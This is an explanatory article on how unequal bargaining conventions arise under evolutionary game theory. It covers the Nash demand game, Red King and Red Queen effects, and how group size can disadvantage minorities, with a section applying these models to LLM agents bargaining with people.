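# Minority disadvantage in bargaining conventions between people and AI agents

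## Bargaining conventions between two groups

A bargaining convention is a settled way of dividing something that two parties can have only if they agree. Examples include how landlords and sharecroppers split a harvest and how couples split the housework. Evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviour spreads through a population as its members copy or repeat what works, offers an explanation of how these conventions arise. In its models, when two groups repeatedly have to divide something, one can end up with a lasting smaller share even if nobody is prejudiced and the groups differ only in size or in how fast they adapt. Philosophers and economists worked this out with human groups in mind, but the same models apply, with some care, when one of the groups consists of AI agents.

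Suppose that people who sell used machinery deal every day with AI agents that buy for large firms. Each sale creates a gain of 10 over what the two sides could get elsewhere, and each side names the share it wants. In the first weeks the demands vary, and many sales fail because the two demands add up to more than 10. A year later nearly every sale goes through, and the same side always takes 6. Nobody imposed that split, but anyone on the other side who holds out for 5 loses the sale. Why the market settled on 6 and 4 instead of an equal split depends largely on which side adapted to the other and whether adapting reduced that side's share.

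### When a division is a convention

The usual starting point is the philosopher David Lewis, whose 1969 book *Convention* treats conventions as solutions to coordination problems, in which people gain by fitting their actions together and can do so in more than one way. Driving on the right is the standard example. Lewis's account is arguably still the standard view in philosophy, according to *Convention for One* (2026), a note on conventions a single person keeps with herself. Under his conditions, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), everyone conforms to a pattern of behavior and expects the others to conform. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes, and wants any last holdout to conform if the rest do. There must also be another pattern that people would have wanted any last holdout to follow if the rest had followed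 it. Lewis required all this to be common knowledge, so that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

Bargaining is hard to reconcile with two of these conditions. The parties have different preferences, since each wants the larger share. Later work in Lewis's tradition allows for this, as did some of the cases behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people whose phone call has dropped. Each would prefer that the other call back and pay, but both would rather pay than not talk. The common knowledge condition is harder to keep. Several philosophers have attacked it, and Tyler Burge argued that people can live by a convention while believing that it has no alternative. Sellers who have only ever received 4, for example, may well believe that a seller's part is worth 4.

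A convention, as the term is used here, is a pattern of behaviour, fair or not, that each party does best to follow as long as the others follow it, although another pattern would also have worked. The economist H. Peyton Young (1996), in *The Economics of Convention*, calls such a pattern "customary, expected and self-enforcing".

### The Nash demand game

Most of the work on bargaining conventions uses the Nash demand game, in which two parties each demand a share of a resource. If the demands add up to no more than the whole resource, each party gets what it demanded. Otherwise, both get little or nothing. O'Connor (2022), in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair*, notes that researchers have used the game to model international trade agreements, sharecropping contracts and the division of household labour. In all of these, many splits would work, the parties rank them differently,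 and there is no deal if both sides demand too much.

The small version of the game allows only three demands, Low, Medium and High. *Minority (dis)advantage in population games* (Bruner, 2017) sets them at 4, 5 and 6 out of 10. Each cell below gives the first party's payoff, then the second party's.

| First party demands | Second demands 4 | Second demands 5 | Second demands 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
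| **4** | 4, 4 | 4, 5 | **4, 6** |
| **5** | 5, 4 | **5, 5** | 0, 0 |
| **6** | **6, 4** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The cells in bold are Nash equilibria, pairs of demands from which neither party can gain by changing its demand alone. At the equal split, a party that raises its demand from 5 to 6 pushes the total to 11 and gets nothing, and a party that drops to 4 gets only 4. At 6/4, the party with 6 already has the most the game offers. If the party with 4 asks for 5, the total is again 11 and it loses the 4 it had. The same holds for 4/6 with the roles reversed. The unequal splits are therefore as self-enforcing as the equal one, and the disadvantaged party helps sustain them by acting in its own interest.

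Demanding 4 pays 4 whatever the partner does, whereas the payoff from demanding 5 or 6 depends on the partner's demand. When partners vary in what they demand, demanding 5 beats demanding 4 on average only if fewer than one in five of them demand 6. Demanding 6 beats demanding 4 only if more than two in three of them demand 4. Someone who faces strangers with no settled habits will therefore often do best by demanding 4.

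Rationality alone does not determine which of the three equilibria the parties reach. As Alexander and Skyrms point out in *Bargaining with Neighbors* (1999), it does not even guarantee that they reach one. Jack may demand 90% because he thinks Jill will ask for 10%, while Jill demands 75% because she thinks Jack will ask for 25%. Each acts sensibly on a reasonable belief, but their demands add up to more than 100%, so both get nothing. Yet when people play the bare game for money in experiments, with no difference between the players' positions, they split equally. Alexander and Skyrms conclude that rational-choice theory cannot explain this.

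### Two rules of change

Evolutionary models replace the single rational choice with a population whose members play many times and adjust as they go. This approach also suits a mixed population of people and machines. Classical game theory assumes that every player has beliefs and desires. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that this assumption does not extend to interaction between humans and AI, and uses evolutionary game theory instead. An evolutionary model needs only a rule that links results to later behaviour, but the rule must be right for each group, and for AI agents it has to be found by experiment.

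The more common rule is the replicator dynamics, under which a strategy spreads in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds its group's average. In the version that moves in rounds, which Bruner uses, the equation is

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) × Fᵢ / F

Here xᵢ(t) is the share of a group that uses strategy i in round t, Fᵢ is the average payoff of those who use it, and F is the average payoff of the whole group. If 30% of a group demand 6, and they earn 10% more than the group's average, then 33% will demand 6 in the next round. A second equation of the same form covers the other group. O’Connor (2017), in *The Cultural Red King Effect*, gives the version in continuous time:

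dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ × (uᵢ − ū)

A strategy's share of its group changes at a rate equal to its current share multiplied by the difference between its payoff, uᵢ, and the group's average payoff, ū. When the two groups play only against each other, both payoffs depend on the other group's current behaviour, so each group's behaviour drives change in the other.

Biologists built the replicator dynamics to describe asexual reproduction. It can also describe people imitating strategies in proportion to their success, and according to Bruner it is formally equivalent to some models of how an individual learns by reinforcement. Two of its properties matter for bargaining. First, a group changes quickly when its current behaviour has a much lower payoff than an alternative, and hardly at all when the difference is small. Second, a demand that nobody makes can never appear, because the dynamics multiplies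 each demand's current share, and zero multiplied by anything is zero.

The other rule, which comes from earlier work by Young, gives each individual a memory. *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000) uses it in a computer simulation that draws pairs of agents at random from a finite population. Each agent remembers what its last m opponents demanded and assumes that the next opponent will demand Low, Medium or High with the same frequencies. It then makes the demand with the highest expected payoff, called its best response. With a small probability, ε, it instead picks a demand at random.

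In an example with possible demands of 4, 5 and 6, each agent applies the rule to its memory of ten encounters. An agent that remembers seven 4s, two 5s and one 6 expects 4 from demanding 4, 4.5 from demanding 5 and 4.2 from demanding 6, so it demands 5. If one of the remembered 5s were a 4 instead, the agent would demand 6, with an expected payoff of 4.8. If it remembered five 4s, two 5s and three 6s, it would demand 4. Agents in the same population can act on quite different memories because each has met different partners. A convention here is a state in which, errors aside, all agents respond to their memories with demands that keep those memories the same.

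The replicator dynamics describes a population so large that chance plays no part once the starting point is fixed. In the memory model, chance enters every round through the pairings and the errors. Unlike the replicator dynamics, best response uses only the ranking of the demands by payoff, so an agent switches as readily for a gain of 0.1 as for a gain of 2.

### Basins of attraction

Under either rule, the same game can end at different conventions depending on where the population starts. The basin of attraction of a convention is the set of starting points from which a population ends at that convention. Researchers usually estimate its size by drawing many starting mixtures at random, simulating the rule of change on each until the population settles, and counting how many runs end at each convention. They then use the count to measure how likely the convention is.

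Alexander and Skyrms simulated a single large population dividing ten dimes, in which each person could demand any whole number of dimes. The equal split was the most likely outcome, but far from certain. Of 100,000 random starts, 62,209 ended with everybody demanding five, 27,469 with a mixture of people demanding four and people demanding six, and 8,801 with a mixture of threes and sevens. The remaining 1,521 ended in more lopsided mixtures.

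Interpreting a basin size as a probability relies on two assumptions. The first is that every starting mixture is equally likely, which may not hold in a real population. For example, if sellers are used to asking for little, a market will start with mostly low demands from sellers. The second is that individuals are paired at random. When Alexander and Skyrms placed 10,000 individuals on a grid, let them bargain only with their eight neighbours and had them copy the most successful one, the equal split took over in more than 99.5% of runs. It took about 16 generations on average, compared with 46 under the replicator dynamics. Basin sizes are best used to compare models with the same assumptions, because they do not directly give real-world probabilities.

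### What group labels change

The populations described so far cannot have a 6/4 convention, because it requires one partner to demand 6 and the other to demand 4, and partners who look alike have no way to tell who should demand which. The philosopher Brian Skyrms showed that when a single population plays the 4/5/6 game under the replicator dynamics, either everybody ends up demanding 5, or two thirds of the population demand 4 and one third demand 6.

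The mixture is stable because both demands earn the same. Someone who demands 6 succeeds only against the two thirds who demand 4, and so averages 4, the same as someone who demands 4. A newcomer who demands 5 averages only about 3.3, because the deal fails whenever the partner demands 6. But the mixture is wasteful. On average, in four of every nine random pairs both people demand 4 and leave 2 units unclaimed, and in one both demand 6 and get nothing. Only the other four pairs use the whole resource. Everyone averages 4, where an equal split would give them 5. Axtell and colleagues found a similar outcome in their memory model, where demands are 30%, 50% and 70%, and called it a fractious state. In the run they report, the average share was only about a quarter of the resource.

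A group label visibly marks which group a partner belongs to, so behaviour can depend on it. With two groups, Blue and Green, a strategy is a pair of demands, one for partners from one's own group and one for partners from the other. There are three possible demands for each kind of partner, which makes nine strategies. Within each group, the possible outcomes are still the equal split or the wasteful mixture. Between the groups, there are three stable outcomes: both demand 5, Blues demand 6 and Greens 4, or Greens demand 6 and Blues 4. All three use up the whole resource. The labels let strangers coordinate on who takes which part, but the same mechanism makes a lasting inequality between the groups possible.

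Bruner illustrates how a population slides into such an inequality. Suppose that Blues and Greens bargain only with each other and that everybody demands either 4 or 6. At the start 60% of Blues and 30% of Greens demand 6. A Blue who demands 6 gets it from the 70% of Greens who demand 4, and so averages 4.2, slightly more than the 4 that a cautious Blue gets. A Green who demands 6 gets it from only 40% of Blues and averages 2.4, far less than a cautious Green. Greens therefore give up demanding 6, which makes it pay better for Blues, which leads more Blues to demand it, which makes it pay worse still for Greens. The replicator equation gives these figures for the first three rounds:

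| Round | Blues demanding 6 | Greens demanding 6 | Payoff to a Blue who demands 6 | Payoff to a Green who demands 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 30% | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 61% | 20% | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 65% | 13% | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 71% | 7% | 5.6 | 1.7 |

Bruner describes the payoff to a demanding Blue as particularly high. At first, however, demanding 6 is only slightly better for Blues, since it stops being the better choice once a third of Greens also demand 6. Almost all the early change is among Greens, who have much more to lose by keeping their demands high. As Greens lower their demands, Blues learn to demand 6. In the end all Blues demand 6 and all Greens demand 4, and no Green can then do better by asking for more.

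The starting share of each group that demands 6 decides which group ends up taking 6. Every possible start is a point in a square, with the share of Blues demanding 6 along one side and the share of Greens demanding 6 along the other. If both groups adapt equally fast, the diagonal divides the square into two equal basins, one leading to each convention, and the group that begins with the larger share demanding 6 ends up taking 6. Neither group therefore has an advantage before the start is known. O'Connor shows that when one group adapts faster, the dividing line bends and one basin grows at the expense of the other. Unequal group sizes can have the same effect. Bruner simulated groups of equal size whose members could also demand 5 and bargained within their own group as well as with the other. Nearly 60% of the simulations ended with an equal split between the groups, and the rest divided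 evenly between the two unequal conventions.

These conventions can form even when the label that separates the groups means nothing. In a simulation by Axtell and colleagues, the agents are identical except for a tag, dark or light, and each agent remembers its opponents' tags and demands. When an agent meets a dark opponent, it responds to what dark opponents have demanded before. The simulation had 50 agents of each kind, with a memory of 20 encounters and random choices a fifth of the time, and the random starting state varied between runs. In one run, agents were close to equal splits both within and between groups after 150 periods. In another, after 225 periods, agents split equally within each group, but dark agents took 70 and left 30 when they met light ones. A third run reached the same inequality between the groups by period 260, and the light agents were also stuck in a fractious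 state among themselves.

Unequal conventions require group labels to stay fixed, however. O'Connor's 2022 survey describes models by Popa and colleagues in which individuals can adopt the other group's label. Disadvantaged individuals then switch, the two groups merge into one, and the unequal convention can't persist. Unequal conventions become less likely as group membership becomes harder to identify.

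### LLM agents as a group

An LLM agent is a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text) that acts in a game or task. In a bargaining experiment, researchers typically give the model a text prompt containing the rules and a record of the agent's past interactions, and the model replies with a demand or an offer. Its parameters usually stay fixed throughout the game, so it can learn from its partners only through that record.

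This looks much like an agent with a limited memory in the sense of Axtell and colleagues, but a language model is not guaranteed to pick the best response to its record. It has habits from its training, and many agents may be copies of one model with the same habits, which would put the whole group near one starting point. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and agents that calculate by the rules of probability in the same bargaining game. The language models negotiated conservatively and accepted most offers, while people made concessions out of a concern for fairness. Two groups with such different habits do not start at a random point of the square.

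In the models, AI agents form a group as long as they carry a label that partners can read and act on. The label can be false. In the experiment behind *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), the researchers told participants that artificial agents held or controlled some of the positions, although every player was human. In such a design, any difference in how people treat "AI" partners must come from the label. An LLM agent can likewise treat people as a group, making one demand of them and another of fellow agents, only if its prompt or the conversation gives it some way to tell the two apart.

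It is less clear that the label is fixed here than it is for the groups O'Connor has in mind, such as those defined by race or gender. An AI agent cannot become a person, but its operator may leave it unlabelled or instruct it to pose as a person. A person can also switch groups by having an agent bargain for them. If agents in the machinery market were getting 6 when they bargained with people, a human seller would have a reason to use one.

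## Why the side that adapts more slowly can get more

O'Connor uses an example from the economist Thomas Schelling to show how being unable to adapt can be an advantage. Two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. One of them pulls off the steering wheel and visibly throws it out of the window. The other driver knows that the first can no longer turn, and swerves. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls having the general idea in graduate school: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

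When a large group changes its behaviour slowly, the other side faces something close to a driver who cannot turn, even if the group's members have no plan. In *The Red King Effect*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) analysed this effect in mutualisms, relationships between two species from which both benefit. Certain ants, for example, protect caterpillars from parasites and feed on a sugary secretion the caterpillars produce. The ants do better if the caterpillars give more food, but the caterpillars do better if they can give less. Bergstrom summarised the finding in the University of Washington's *In mutually beneficial relationship slowest evolving species gains upper hand* (2002): "Species that evolve fast give in more to pressure than species that evolve slowly."

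This surprised biologists, who were used to thinking of evolution as a race in which a predator that evolves too slowly loses its prey. They call this the Red Queen effect, after the chess queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run just to stay where she is. A chess king moves only one square at a time, so Bergstrom and Lachmann called the opposite pattern the Red King effect. For conventions, a Red King effect means that the side that adapts more slowly is more likely to reach the convention it prefers, and a Red Queen effect means that the faster side is. Bargaining can produce either effect, depending on how much a side gets from a cautious demand compared with a bold one.

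### A game with two demands

The mechanism is easiest to see when two groups play the demand game with only Low and High, without the equal split. The shares, L and H, add up to 10, and L is less than 5, so a deal fails only if both sides demand High. There are two conventions, and each group prefers the one in which it gets H.

Demanding Low yields L for certain, while demanding High yields on average H times the share of Low demanders on the other side. High is therefore the better demand only when that share exceeds L/H. This threshold is two thirds for a 4/6 split and one ninth for a 1/9 split. Someone who demands High in the 4/6 game gives up a certain 4 for a chance at 6, which is worthwhile only if most of the other side demands Low, whereas in the 1/9 game they give up only 1 for a chance at 9.

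Let x be the share of the fast group that demands Low, and y the share of the slow group that demands Low. The replicator dynamics becomes

dx/dt = r × x(1 − x)(L − Hy)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(L − Hx)

The last bracket in each line is the payoff from Low minus the payoff from High, and Low spreads when this difference is positive. The multiplier r is the fast group's speed divided by the slow group's. With r = 3, the fast group changes three times as quickly as the slow group would in the same position. O'Connor's simulations run in rounds, and the fast group updates r times for each update by the slow group. The difference in speed is an input to the equations. Among people, a difference in group size is enough to create this difference in speed.

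### Two histories from the same start

Suppose that the split is 4/6, r is 3, and half of each group starts by demanding Low. If the two groups adapted equally fast, they would remain mirror images of each other and neither could get ahead, so any advantage here comes from speed. The equations give this history:

| Fast group demanding Low | Slow group demanding Low | Payoff from High in the fast group | Payoff from High in the slow group |
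|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 67% | 53% | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 81% | 50% | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| 94% | 40% | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| 99% | 25% | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| 100% | 0% | – | 6.0 |

At the start, demanding High yields 3 on average and demanding Low yields 4, so both groups drift towards Low. By the time two thirds of the fast group demand Low, the share of the slow group doing so has risen only from 50% to 53%. High now yields the slow group as much as Low does, and soon it yields more, so the slow group moves back towards High. The fast group keeps moving towards Low, because High would yield it more only if over two thirds of the slow group demanded Low. The slow group ends up with 6 and the fast group with 4.

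Each member of the fast group who switches to Low earns more by doing so, given how the slow group is behaving at that moment. But each switch also makes High more profitable for the slow group. In a book chapter on the same effect, Bergstrom and Lachmann describe slow evolution as tying a species' hands, which lets it commit to threats. Here the slow group benefits without any member making a threat, because enough of its members are still demanding High when the fast group adjusts.

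Now change the split to 1/9 and keep everything else the same.

| Fast group demanding Low | Slow group demanding Low | Payoff from High in the fast group | Payoff from High in the slow group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 11% | 42% | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.2% | 50% | 4.5 | 0.02 |
| 0% | 100% | 9.0 | – |

High yields 4.5 at the start and Low only 1, so both groups drift towards High, and again the fast group gets there first. Once only one in nine of its members still demands Low, High is no longer better than Low for the slow group. Most of the slow group has moved to High by then, and its members begin to return to Low. The fast group ends with 9 and the slow group with 1. In Schelling's example, the fast group corresponds to the driver who gets rid of the steering wheel first.

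Bergstrom's remark about giving in to pressure fits the 4/6 game but not this one. A group that adapts quickly gives way sooner when both sides demand too much, but it also raises its demand sooner when both demand too little.

### The boundary between the basins

A 50/50 start is only one point in the square of possible starts. To find how likely each convention is, one needs the line that separates the two basins of attraction. Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and leaves x on one side and y on the other:

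(L − Hx) / (x(1 − x)) dx = r × (L − Hy) / (y(1 − y)) dy

Integrating both sides shows that the quantity F(x) − rF(y) stays constant as the groups adapt, where

F(x) = L ln x + (H − L) ln(1 − x)

Every history therefore follows a curve on which F(x) − rF(y) has a single value. The boundary is one of these curves. It runs through the balance point, where both shares equal L/H and neither demand pays more than the other for anyone. The balance point is unstable, and a small push sends the groups towards one convention or the other. Since x and y both equal L/H there, the boundary satisfies

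F(L/H) − F(x) = r × [F(L/H) − F(y)]

with x and y both above the threshold or both below it.

F is highest at L/H and falls on either side. If r is 1, the equation gives x = y, the diagonal. If r is larger than 1, F has to fall further for x than for y, so on the boundary x is further from the threshold than y. Near the balance point, x is about √r times as far from the threshold as y, or about 1.7 times as far when r = 3.

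In the 4/6 game, suppose that half of the slow group starts by demanding Low. At equal speeds, the fast group would reach its preferred convention if fewer than 50% of its members started with Low. With r = 3, that threshold drops to 38%, so the fast group has to start more aggressively than the slow one, with more than 62% demanding High, to get 6. If 80% of the slow group starts with Low, the speed difference helps the fast group instead. The fast group then gets 6 even if as many as 87% of its members start with Low.

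The boundary thus bends in favour of the slow side in one part of the square and in favour of the fast side in another. The threshold determines how large each part is. Drawing a line across the square at L/H in each direction gives four rectangles:

| Shares demanding Low at the start | What follows | Part of the square, 4/6 | Part of the square, 1/9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both below the threshold | Both groups move towards Low, which favours the slow side | 44% | 1% |
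| Both above the threshold | Both groups move towards High, which favours the fast side | 11% | 79% |
| Fast group below, slow group above | The fast side takes High at any speed | 22% | 10% |
| Fast group above, slow group below | The slow side takes High at any speed | 22% | 10% |

The last two rectangles are always equal in size, so they cancel out. Of the other two, the one that favours the slow side is larger when the threshold is above one half, and the one that favours the fast side is larger when it is below. So when the two sides have the same payoffs, a threshold above one half produces a Red King effect and a threshold below one half produces a Red Queen effect. With 10 to divide, the threshold is one half when the Low demand is 3⅓.

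Measuring the areas on either side of the boundary shows how strong the effect is.

| Speed ratio r | Starts from which the slow side gets 6 in the 4/6 game | Starts from which the slow side gets 9 in the 1/9 game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 56% | 34% |
| 8 | 60% | 24% |
| No limit | 67% | 11% |

The slow side's advantage in the 4/6 game is modest. A group that adapts eight times as fast as its partners still gets the larger share from 40% of the starting points. The advantage also has a ceiling, however large the difference in speed. A group that adapts almost instantly settles on its best response before the slow group has moved. It chooses Low if fewer than L/H of the slow group initially demand Low, and High otherwise. If every starting share is equally likely, the slow side therefore gets High with probability L/H, which is two thirds in the 4/6 game and one ninth in the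 other. O'Connor points to the same ceiling, noting that the position of the balance point limits how far the boundary can bend.

### How general the rule is

At a threshold of exactly one half, the speed of adaptation should not affect the odds. Jost and Li (2018), in *Individual strategies in complementarity games and population dynamics*, analyse such a case, which amounts to demanding either 1 or 2 out of 3. They find that the two basins stay the same size even when one population adapts more slowly. The boundary between the basins still bends, but each basin gains as much as it loses.

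The same rule holds in the game Bergstrom and Lachmann studied, which has slightly different payoffs. Each species can be generous or selfish. A selfish individual that meets a generous one gets 2 and leaves it 1, two selfish individuals get nothing, and two generous ones get k each. If a share y of the other species is generous, a selfish individual gets 2y on average and a generous one gets ky + (1 − y). The two are equal when y = 1/(3 − k), which is above one half exactly when k is greater than 1. This matches the result as Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017) restate it in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, where the slower species has the larger basin if k is above 1 and the smaller one if k is below 1. In the original example k is 1.5, so the threshold is two thirds, and the equations are identical to those of the 4/6 game apart from the unit of time.

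This makes the Red King effect less general than Bergstrom and Lachmann suggest in their abstract, where they state without conditions that the slowly evolving species is likely to gain a disproportionate share. Veller and colleagues use the term true mutualism only when k is below 1, where both species would rather be at either convention than fail to coordinate. In that case, the faster species has the advantage. When k is above 1, a generous individual does better with a generous partner than at the convention that favours the other species, so the relationship is partly exploitative.

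The objection is weaker for bargaining. In the demand game, someone who demands Low gets L whatever the partner does, so they never do better by failing to coordinate than by accepting the less favourable convention. The slow side still gains whenever L is more than half of H. Which effect appears in bargaining conventions therefore depends on the size of the smaller share. Mildly unequal conventions tend to favour the slow side, and very unequal ones the fast side.

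This pattern holds when the equal split is put back. O'Connor simulated the game with demands of 4, 5 and 6, using speed ratios from 1 to 10 and 10,000 random starts. The slower group was again more likely to end up with 6 and less likely to get 4. When the Low demand was below 3, the faster group had the advantage.

A rough calculation shows why the switch comes at about that point. If the other side's demands are evenly spread over the three options, the average payoff is 4 for Low, 3.3 for Medium and 2 for High, so a group that adapts quickly begins by moving towards Low. With demands of 1, 5 and 9, the averages are 1, 3.3 and 3. High is now much better than Low, so a quick group abandons Low first. Low and High have equal payoffs when the Low demand is 2.5. But Medium has the highest payoff in the more unequal game, so many starting points there lead to the equal split, and speed affects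 fewer of the outcomes.

All these results concern which convention the groups reach first. Veller and colleagues find that some of these results reverse over much longer periods, when rare mutations can move populations from one convention to another.

### More than two players

Bargaining and mutualisms often involve more than two parties. Many ants can look after one caterpillar, for example. *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games* (Gokhale and Traulsen, 2012) extended Bergstrom and Lachmann's model to such cases. It used the snowdrift game, named after two drivers stuck behind a bank of snow. Getting home is worth 2 to each driver, and clearing the road costs 1. If both shovel, they share the cost and each ends up with 1.5. If only one shovels, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 2. If neither does, both get nothing. These are the payoffs in Bergstrom and Lachmann's example,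 with shovelling as the generous choice.

In the version for d players, each individual meets d − 1 members of the other species. One generous player is enough to produce the benefit for everyone, and all the generous players share the cost. With two players, selfishness is the better strategy only if more than two thirds of the other species are generous. With 20 players, that threshold falls to 6.3%.

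This happens because one generous partner out of 19 is enough. If 6.3% of the other species are generous, there is a 71% chance that at least one of the 19 partners is. A selfish individual then earns about 1.42 on average. A generous one is sure of the benefit but bears part of the cost, and also earns about 1.42. If more than 6.3% of the other species are generous, selfish individuals earn more than generous ones.

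Both species therefore start above the threshold in 88% of the square and below it in only 0.4%. From almost every start, both become more selfish, and the one that does so first leaves the other to do the work. Gokhale and Traulsen compared the two-player and 20-player versions with one species evolving eight times as fast as the other. Most starts led to the outcome that the slower species preferred when there were two players, but to the one that the faster species preferred when there were 20.

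Even a small imbalance in numbers can remove the slow species' advantage. In another example with the same eightfold difference in speed, each member of the slow species still deals with one partner, but each member of the fast species deals with two. The fast species then does better by being selfish once 44% of the slow species are generous, down from 67%, and this change is enough to cancel the advantage.

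Adding parties doesn't always help the fast side. It lowers the balance point in the snowdrift game because one generous player can make up for the selfishness of all the others. In many negotiations, however, a single excessive demand can block a deal. Suppose that a High demand of 6 succeeds only if all 19 partners demand Low, while a Low demand still yields a certain 4. High is then worthwhile only if at least two thirds of such groups of partners contain no High demander, which requires about 98% of the other side to demand Low. Here, adding parties raises the balance point and strengthens the Red King effect. The effect of group size therefore depends on whether the deal needs restraint from one participant or from all of them.

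Rewards can also shift the balance point. Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects in mutualisms*, added a reward to the multiplayer snowdrift game that depends on how many individuals cooperate. With 19 partners, an eightfold difference in speed and no reward, the faster species had the advantage. As the reward grew, the balance point rose past one half and the advantage passed to the slower species. In games between pairs, the balance point was above one half whatever the reward, so rewards could not shift the advantage from the slower species to the faster one.

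Gao and colleagues also let the two species differ in their rewards or number of participants. Each species then has its own threshold, so comparing the rectangles no longer works, and the researchers estimated the basins by simulation. Changing either difference could turn a Red King effect into a Red Queen effect or the reverse. Both differences also mattered when the species evolved at the same speed. The species with the smaller reward had more reason to let the other do the work, and ended up with more of the benefit. The species with fewer participants also received more. An unequal convention therefore does not by itself show that one side adapted faster, because a difference in what the two sides stand to gain can produce the same result.

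## How group size sets the speed of adaptation

Bergstrom and Lachmann assumed that one of their two species adapts faster than the other, without explaining why. That is a modest assumption in biology, since some species reproduce faster than others. But two groups of people learn in much the same way, so a cultural version of the effect needs another source for the difference in speed. Bruner found one in group size. Members of a small group meet the large group constantly, while members of the large group seldom meet the small one, so the small group adapts to the large one faster. In the 4/5/6 demand game, this often leaves the small group with 4.

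The cultural Red King effect is a Red King effect in which the minority adapts faster only because its members meet majority members more often than majority members meet them. In Bruner's model, members of both groups value the resource equally and follow the same learning rule.

### Encounters and stakes

Suppose that 20% of a population is Green and 80% is Blue, and that people meet at random. Greens then have 80% of their encounters with the other group and Blues only 20%, so how the groups behave towards each other matters four times as much to a Green's average payoff as to a Blue's.

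Under the replicator dynamics, strategies spread or shrink in proportion to differences in payoff, so the group with more at stake adapts faster. Suppose that half of each group demands 4 from the other group and half demands 6. When a Green meets a Blue, demanding 6 yields 3 on average, which is 1 less than demanding 4. Over all encounters, including those within the group, demanding 6 instead of 4 lowers a Green's average payoff by 0.8 and a Blue's by 0.2. Greens therefore give up demanding 6 four times as quickly as Blues.

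In the continuous version of the replicator dynamics, the speed ratio r is the size of the majority divided by the size of the minority, if people's demands on one group are initially unrelated to their demands on the other. The ratio is 3 for a minority of 25%, 8 for one in nine, and 99 for 1%.

Stakes can also differ for reasons other than group size. *The Evolution of Scientific Credit* (2025) models a senior and a junior researcher who must agree on the order of their names on a paper. A senior researcher who contributes more has more to lose if the collaboration fails, so they adapt faster. They come to accept a norm that secures the collaboration but may deny them a first authorship they deserved.

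### The demand game with unequal groups

Bruner repeated his simulations of the 4/5/6 game with groups of different sizes. The table compares equal-sized groups with a population that is 1% Green.

| Convention between the groups | Greens are 50% | Greens are 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand 5 | Nearly 60% of runs | About 31% |
| Greens demand 4, Blues demand 6 | About 20% | About 62% |
| Greens demand 6, Blues demand 4 | About 20% | Under 7% |

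The minority is three times as likely to end up with 4 as it would be if the two groups were the same size. Equal splits become less likely, which accounts for most of the increase. Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin (2019), in *On the emergence of minority disadvantage*, ran the same game under the replicator dynamics and found the same pattern. As the majority grew, conventions that favoured it became more common, while equal splits and conventions that favoured the minority became rarer.

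A short calculation comes close to the figures for the 1% minority. A group this small adapts so quickly that it settles on its best response to the majority before the majority has changed much. Demanding 4 is the best response if more than a fifth of the majority demand 6 and fewer than two thirds demand 4. If every mixture of demands in the majority is equally likely, demanding 4 is the best response to 62% of mixtures, demanding 5 to 30%, and demanding 6 to 8%.

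The cautious demand can be the best response even to a group that contains many fair-minded people. In a lecture, O'Connor (2025) describes a population where 20% demand 4, half demand 5 and 30% demand 6. Against this population, demanding 5 earns 3.5 on average and demanding 6 earns 1.2, while demanding 4 always earns 4. A minority that adapts quickly to such a majority will therefore demand 4, and the majority then slowly learns that it can get 6 from the minority.

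Under the resulting convention, each member of the minority loses far more than each member of the majority gains. Suppose that members of the same group split equally with each other. If every encounter ended in an equal split, everyone would average 5. With a minority of 1%, a Green concedes in almost every encounter and averages 4.01, while a Blue rarely meets a Green to take advantage of and averages 5.01. The Blues' total gain equals the Greens' total loss, but it is spread over 99 times as many people.

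### Meeting one's own group more often

People tend to associate with people like themselves, which might protect a minority. To test this, Bruner added a level of correlation, e. A person's chance of meeting someone from the other group is (1 − e) times that group's share of the population, so people meet at random when e = 0 and never meet the other group when e = 1.

With 20% Greens, 80% Blues and e = 0.2, Greens have 64% of their encounters with Blues, and Blues have 16% of theirs with Greens. Both figures are a fifth lower than before, so the ratio is still four to one. Each group adapts to the other more slowly, by the same factor, so the groups take longer to reach a convention, but this does not affect which one they reach. In Bruner's simulations with a 1% minority, the minority's chance of ending up with 4 was the same at every level of correlation he reported.

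Correlation doesn't make a convention that disadvantages the minority less likely, but it raises the minority's average payoff once that convention is in place. If Greens get 4 from Blues and 5 from each other, a Green averages 4.2 under random meeting and 4.36 with e = 0.2. In the rarer case where Greens get 6 from Blues, the same correlation lowers their average from 5.8 to 5.64.

### Which ways of learning produce the effect

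So far the effect has relied on one property of the replicator dynamics, which is that people change faster when they have more to gain. Bruner also found it under three other standard rules:

- Under the Smith dynamic, people compare their own strategy with an alternative and switch at a rate proportional to the gain.
- The Brown-von Neumann-Nash dynamic has people switch to strategies that beat their group's average, and they do so faster the larger the margin.
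- Under the logit dynamic, people usually choose the better strategy but sometimes make mistakes, and mistakes are rarer when more is at stake.

Under all three, a difference worth 0.8 to a Green and 0.2 to a Blue has more influence on the Green.

Under the standard best-response dynamics, the speed of adaptation doesn't depend on the size of the potential gain. In each period, a fixed fraction of each group switches to whatever would have done best against the previous period's behaviour. A Blue who could gain 0.2 by treating Greens differently switches as readily as a Green who could gain 0.8. The two groups therefore adapt at the same speed whatever their sizes, and Bruner found no cultural Red King effect under these dynamics.

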